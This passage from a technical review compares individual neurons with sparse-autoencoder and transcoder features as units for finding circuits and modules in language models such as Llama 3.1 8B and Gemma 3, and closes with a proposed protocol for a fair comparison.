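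Features are also easier to interpret than neurons at activations below their strongest. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by showing a language model ten passages for each of two units and asking it which unit another passage belonged to.

### Circuits of similar size

The claim that features give smaller circuits partly depends on what researchers count as a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that earlier circuit studies compared features with the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the MLP's hidden units. Each hidden unit writes to many of those entries, so a mechanism with few hidden units can look spread across many of them.

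The researchers compared both kinds of unit with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. The model had to prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent", and harder sentences had another noun between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the most important units and 40 new pairs to test them.

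Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The researchers kept a circuit and replaced everything outside it with average activations, then did the reverse. They scored the two results as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad
\text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{without circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}} .$$

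Here m_none is the model's score when average activations replace every unit. If the full model scores 5, m_none is 1, the circuit alone scores 4.6, and the model without the circuit scores 1.4, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries. Ranking units with integrated gradients still left them somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Ranking with RelP, another attribution method, removed this difference, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

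RelP estimates a unit's importance from one backward pass, holding attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each MLP's nonlinearity fixed. Gated MLPs multiply two signals, so RelP halves the gradient through that multiplication to avoid double counting. For example, if the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by the derivative of the product with respect to that signal gives 6 for each, or 12 in all.

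The researchers found similar patterns in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama without matching pairs of sentences. The test was also fairly generous to features, because the SAE's error term could join the circuit if it was important enough. Still, agreement in template sentences is a narrow grammatical task, and the neurons involved may be unusually easy to isolate. The result is also about the size of a circuit, which could contain several modules or none.

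The same researchers then studied a circuit for the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP to find 257 important neurons, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. The groups match the roles that other researchers had found with features: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Scaling the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name another state's capital.

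A single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the dataset's 50 questions. These results show that small groups of neurons can have clear roles, but not that the whole circuit divides cleanly, because the researchers chose 23 neurons by hand and left the other 234 ungrouped.

Addition allows a closer comparison between neuron groups and feature groups. Earlier research had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that write the sum into a small subspace of the MLP's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to a dictionary of about 131,000 transcoder features and found 87 features. Ablating the 28 neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, and ablating the 87 features lowered it to 30.6%.

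The neuron group is smaller, and removing it does slightly more damage. However, subtracting features leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in place, which may still carry part of the sum. The neurons also make up a larger share of their layer (0.2%) than the features do of their dictionary (0.07%).

Of the 87 features, 63 closely resemble one of the neurons. Removing only those 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both sets lowered accuracy much further, so the 24 seem able to partly make up for the loss of the 63, much as the "an" neurons do for one another.

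### Grouping neurons and features by description

Patel and colleagues ran the only matched test of grouping, applying their description-based method to both neurons and transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B. They used the same 100 questions about state and national capitals for both. They based the neuron descriptions on the same type and amount of text as the feature descriptions, and described positive and negative activations separately.

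| Average per graph | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in a group | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Left ungrouped | 17.8 | 116.0 |
| Total | 44.6 | 148.1 |
| Share grouped | 60.2% | 21.6% |

Patel and colleagues take the lower share of neurons grouped as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. But the method grouped more neurons than features, and it started from a larger pool of neurons. Patel and colleagues kept about 150 neurons per graph so that the method would group similar numbers of neurons and features. A larger pool includes more of the less influential units, which are more likely to be irrelevant to the prompt. The method leaves irrelevant units ungrouped, so a larger pool should lower the share.

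Their experiments on 15 other graphs give an estimate of how much pool size matters. The method grouped 54% of the top 50 features and 45% of the top 150. If the capitals graphs behave similarly, pool size explains only a small part of the gap between 60% and 22%. A direct test would group only the top 45 neurons. Its result can't be determined from the published averages, because the share would be 72% if all 32 grouped neurons were among the top 45.

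The two runs also used different attribution programs, so they may have selected units from different parts of the computation. Neuron descriptions based on strong activations may not fit a neuron that is only moderately active on the prompt. This is a real difficulty with neurons, but descriptions drawn from the whole activation range might reduce it.

Some neuron graphs lacked important groups. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont group and the neuron graph did not. For one about Wilmington, Delaware, the neuron graph lacked the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. Patel and colleagues report no coherence scores or causal tests for the neuron groups, so the experiment shows which units the method can group more easily but not which groups describe the model better.

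There is even less evidence about whether feature modules are better separated than neuron clusters. ADAG's best clustering of neurons on state capitals had a silhouette score of only 0.19, and no published study appears to have calculated the same score for features on the same prompts.

### Neuron groups from ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest causal test of neuron groups. They looked for recurring groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing any behaviours in advance. Half of the text in their main dataset came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical pages. They added a smaller set of prompts for code, quizzes and other behaviours they expected to depend on a few neurons. Their procedure has four steps.

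1. For each of about ten million prompts, score every neuron at the last token and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Count the prompts on which two neurons are both in the top five for their layers, and convert the count to a z-score. Join the two if they share at least five prompts and the z-score is at least 8.
3. Divide the graph with the Leiden algorithm and the Constant Potts Model at six density thresholds. Pool all groups of up to 128 neurons, leaving out 17 neurons that matter on more than 20% of prompts.
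4. Test the groups for necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity on about nine million new prompts.

The score in the first step estimates how much a neuron affects the model's most likely next token, ŷ:

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right| ,$$

where h is the neuron's activation. The z-score keeps frequently important neurons from joining everything. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 10,000 of ten million prompts. By chance they would share about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3, so they would need about 36 shared prompts to reach a z-score of 8.

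This search found the six "an" neurons described earlier. The full group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with the article "an". The median divergence of 4.99 reported earlier came from removing all six neurons on 8,000 prompts chosen only because they ended with "an".

Removing every neuron in the same six layers, except four that matter on many prompts, gave a median of only 3.15. Removing the six neurons alone therefore did more damage than removing them along with almost all the other neurons in their layers. This suggests that some of those other neurons push the model toward a wrong word when the six are missing.

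Other groups are less redundant than the "an" neurons. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, at least four layers' on 8.7%, and at least twelve layers' on 3.3%. When limited to 16 neurons, the groups still explained at least one layer's contribution on 6.7%. The shuffled control groups described earlier reached about 3%, so roughly a third of the 10.3% could be due to chance. "Explained" also means only that a group accounts for what the tested layers contribute, and the other layers may contribute a large share.

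Coverage depended heavily on how neurons were scored. In a smaller experiment, groups based on activation size alone covered 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups, while groups based on activation and gradient covered 9.9%. Neurons that fire strongly together therefore make poor modules in this model. Features might behave differently because they are inactive on most tokens, but this result is a reason to check modules based on co-activation against a measure of influence.

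A language model classified the groups found at one density threshold.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completing set phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Holding back a particular word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Layout and code syntax | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammatical agreement and word forms | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of one subject | 3.0% | 9.0% |
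| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of these behaviours concern wording, grammar and layout. Neuron groups for retrieval and computation explained less than 0.2% of all test prompts. Most studies of feature modules have looked at facts or arithmetic, so their evidence hardly overlaps with the evidence on neuron groups.

Shilov and colleagues scored and ablated neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so they could miss a group of neurons that work at different positions. The roughly 90% of prompts without an explanation may involve computations spread over many neurons, or computations that the search failed to find.

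No published study appears to have applied the same three tests to SAE or transcoder features on a large general corpus, so it is unknown whether the coverage of 10.3% is low or high relative to features.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Feature modules and neuron clusters may also overlap, because many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. In the gated MLPs of most recent models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Different input directions produce strongly positive and strongly negative activations, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each sign as its own unit. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test) with those of the same neuron.

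Such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 of these units in each layer, and a random direction's best match among that many other random directions would have a similarity of about 0.09.

The table shows the prevalence of neuron features two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models. The threshold is 0.6, and each dictionary has about 262,000 features.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
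|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features account for so many activations because, on average, they fire more than ten times as often as other features. At the same depth in Llama 3.1 8B, they account for 59% to 65% of activations. In attribution graphs from eight of nine transcoders, they also make up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers. Their share is at most 33% in the first third, so much of this overlap is specific to later layers.

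In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron. A cut-off on the neuron's activation predicted very accurately whether the feature would fire, so many of these features behave like a neuron with its weaker activations removed. Keeping only the 64 or so most active neurons in each layer may give much of the same benefit without a dictionary.

Suppose a module has ten late-layer features, six of which match neurons. The analyst can ablate those six neurons, separately ablate the whole module, and compare the effects. If the effects are nearly the same, the other four features add little, and neurons alone would have been enough to find the module.

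### Recurrence and accuracy of the other features

Features that match no neuron could still justify using a dictionary if they are reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random seed. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred under both seeds, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, about 22,000 recurred, and 48% were neuron features. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide therefore only slightly more than doubled the number of features that recurred.

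Many of the features that matched no neuron had also changed little during training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, their encoder directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, compared with close to zero for features that matched a neuron. Modules built from the unmatched features may therefore partly reflect the dictionary's random starting point.

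JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. At the same width, about 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 matched neurons, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. These results don't support the general claim that only neuron features are repeatable. The recurring features that match no neuron are a good place to look for modules that an analysis of neurons would miss, though Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study what these features represent.

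They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it approximates. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. It was about the same with only neuron features and about 0.05 with only the other features. In the late layers, keeping an equal number of the model's own neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

This result affects any graph with edges based on derivatives or transcoder weights. An edge into or out of a feature that matches no neuron could describe the transcoder's computation much better than the model's. But the test covers only small changes, so some of these features could still predict the effects of larger interventions.

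They replaced each MLP with its most active neurons followed by a linear correction. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, than those of models with transcoders, but the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures, which agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' findings.

The correction helps because dropping thousands of weakly active neurons changes the size and direction of the output in a partly predictable way. But Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, the same measure on which the neurons scored better. A fairer comparison would add the same correction to the transcoder's output.

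At a practical number of active units, attribution graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, meaning that a larger share of influence traced back to the prompt. Graphs built from TopK transcoders did worse than neuron graphs, so a comparison with only one kind of transcoder could have favoured either transcoders or neurons.

### Concepts that no single neuron represents

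The clearest evidence favoring features over neurons comes from specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they picked the unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the pair from either word without the other, then looked at the passage that activated it most. In Gemma 3 4B, that passage contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

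Groups of neurons still carried the information. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a passage with the pair than to one without it. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.89 for single neurons, depending on the layer, 0.98 to 0.99 for combinations of eight neurons, and 0.96 to 0.99 for single features. One feature can thus replace a group of neurons, so counting members will make the feature graph look simpler even when both graphs carry the same information.

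This advantage also depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7% for a transcoder with nested training but 2.6% for a plain TopK one. Neurons from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which splits its MLPs into many small expert networks, matched 20.1% of the pairs. Such models have many more neurons, so a dictionary may be less necessary for them.

On a more general set of 113 classification tasks, single neurons did as well as or better than single transcoder features in all eight models tested, with an average AUC 0.01 to 0.07 higher. Features seem most useful for concepts that are individually rare but common across a large corpus, and less useful for broad categories such as sentiment or programming language.

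Features can separate meanings that a single neuron combines. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", a second to many colour words, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". A TopK transcoder has two features whose strongest examples contain only the word "red".

The two features' output directions are approximately weighted sums of four neurons' directions, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the closest single neuron. The dictionary captures a combination that an analyst of single neurons could easily overlook, though one who groups neurons might still find it if the neurons often influence the same predictions.

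### How each side can respond

Neuron groups cover only a tenth of prompts, mostly for simple behaviours. A researcher who prefers features can argue that superposition matters in the remaining prompts and that better dictionaries would help. The word pairs and the recurring JumpReLU features make this plausible, but without the same causal tests on features, nobody knows whether features would cover more of those prompts.

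A researcher who prefers neurons can reply that a neuron is an exact part of the model, while a feature must be validated both as a description of the model and as a member of a module. The results on recurrence and Jacobians support this reply for late layers and TopK transcoders, but less well for early layers, where neurons overlap less with features and more often have several meanings.

A neuron's exactness doesn't make it a useful unit, just as a transistor is an exact part of a computer but a poor unit for explaining a spreadsheet. Defenders of features can also fairly raise this objection to single neurons, but groups of neurons can be useful units, as the "an" and addition groups show.

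Choosing only one kind of unit may also be a mistake. An analyst could use neurons where features merely duplicate them, and add features that recur across random seeds and improve predictions. No published study appears to have tested modules from such a mixed graph.

### A fair comparison

The studies above differ in their models, prompts, attribution methods or tests, so their numbers can't be ranked directly. A fair experiment would change only whether the modules are made of features or neurons.

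1. **Use the same model and prompts.** Include grammar, factual recall, arithmetic, specific word pairs and ordinary text. Form the groups on one set of documents and test them on another. Train at least two dictionaries with different seeds, and treat positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units.
2. **Use the same attribution method.** Apply RelP to both kinds of unit, with the same target tokens, positions and frozen parts of the model. Try a second method as well, since the choice between RelP and integrated gradients decided whether neuron circuits were as small as SAE circuits.
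3. **Match the node budget in two ways.** Compare graphs with the same number of nodes, then compare graphs that retain the same share of total attribution.
4. **Use the same edges and partition method.** Join units that influence the same predictions more often than chance, and divide both graphs with the Leiden algorithm. Search the same number of density settings and allow the same range of group sizes.
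5. **Run the same causal tests.** Measure necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity in the same layers, with the same replacement values. For features, report sufficiency with and without the reconstruction error.
6. **Use the same controls.** For each kind of unit, shuffle members between groups within each layer and repeat the tests. Also measure the damage to unrelated tasks and ordinary text.
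7. **Describe the groups in the same way.** Use passages from the full activation range, and equal numbers of units when calculating the share grouped.
8. **Test recurrence.** Rebuild both graphs from new text and retrain the dictionary. Match feature modules by their effects, since their members may change.

The two budgets in the third step matter because a fixed cut-off can favour features. Suppose a concept contributes 0.4 to a logit, through one feature in the dictionary and through four neurons that contribute 0.1 each. A cut-off of 0.2 per node keeps the feature but removes all four neurons, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the neurons don't represent the concept. Retaining the same share of total attribution would keep the concept in both graphs, as one node in the feature graph and four in the neuron graph.

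The same density setting in the fourth step can produce large groups in one graph and small ones in another, because edge weights depend on how often each unit is important. The analyst should choose settings that give the graphs similar group sizes on the discovery documents, and fix these settings before looking at the test results.

Three further versions would help explain any difference: one with only neuron features, one with only the remaining features, and one with only the strongest neuron activations. If feature modules beat ordinary neurons but not the strongest neuron activations, the benefit may come from removing weak activations. If modules made from the remaining features pass the causal tests on many prompts, the dictionary provides something that single neurons don't.

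The analyst should also record which prompts each method explains, because the overlap affects whether to use both. Suppose neuron groups explain 10% of prompts and feature modules explain 12%. If both methods explain the same 9%, the analyst could use features alone and lose only 1% of prompts. If they share only 2%, adding neurons to features would raise coverage from 12% to 20%, and it would be worth building both graphs.
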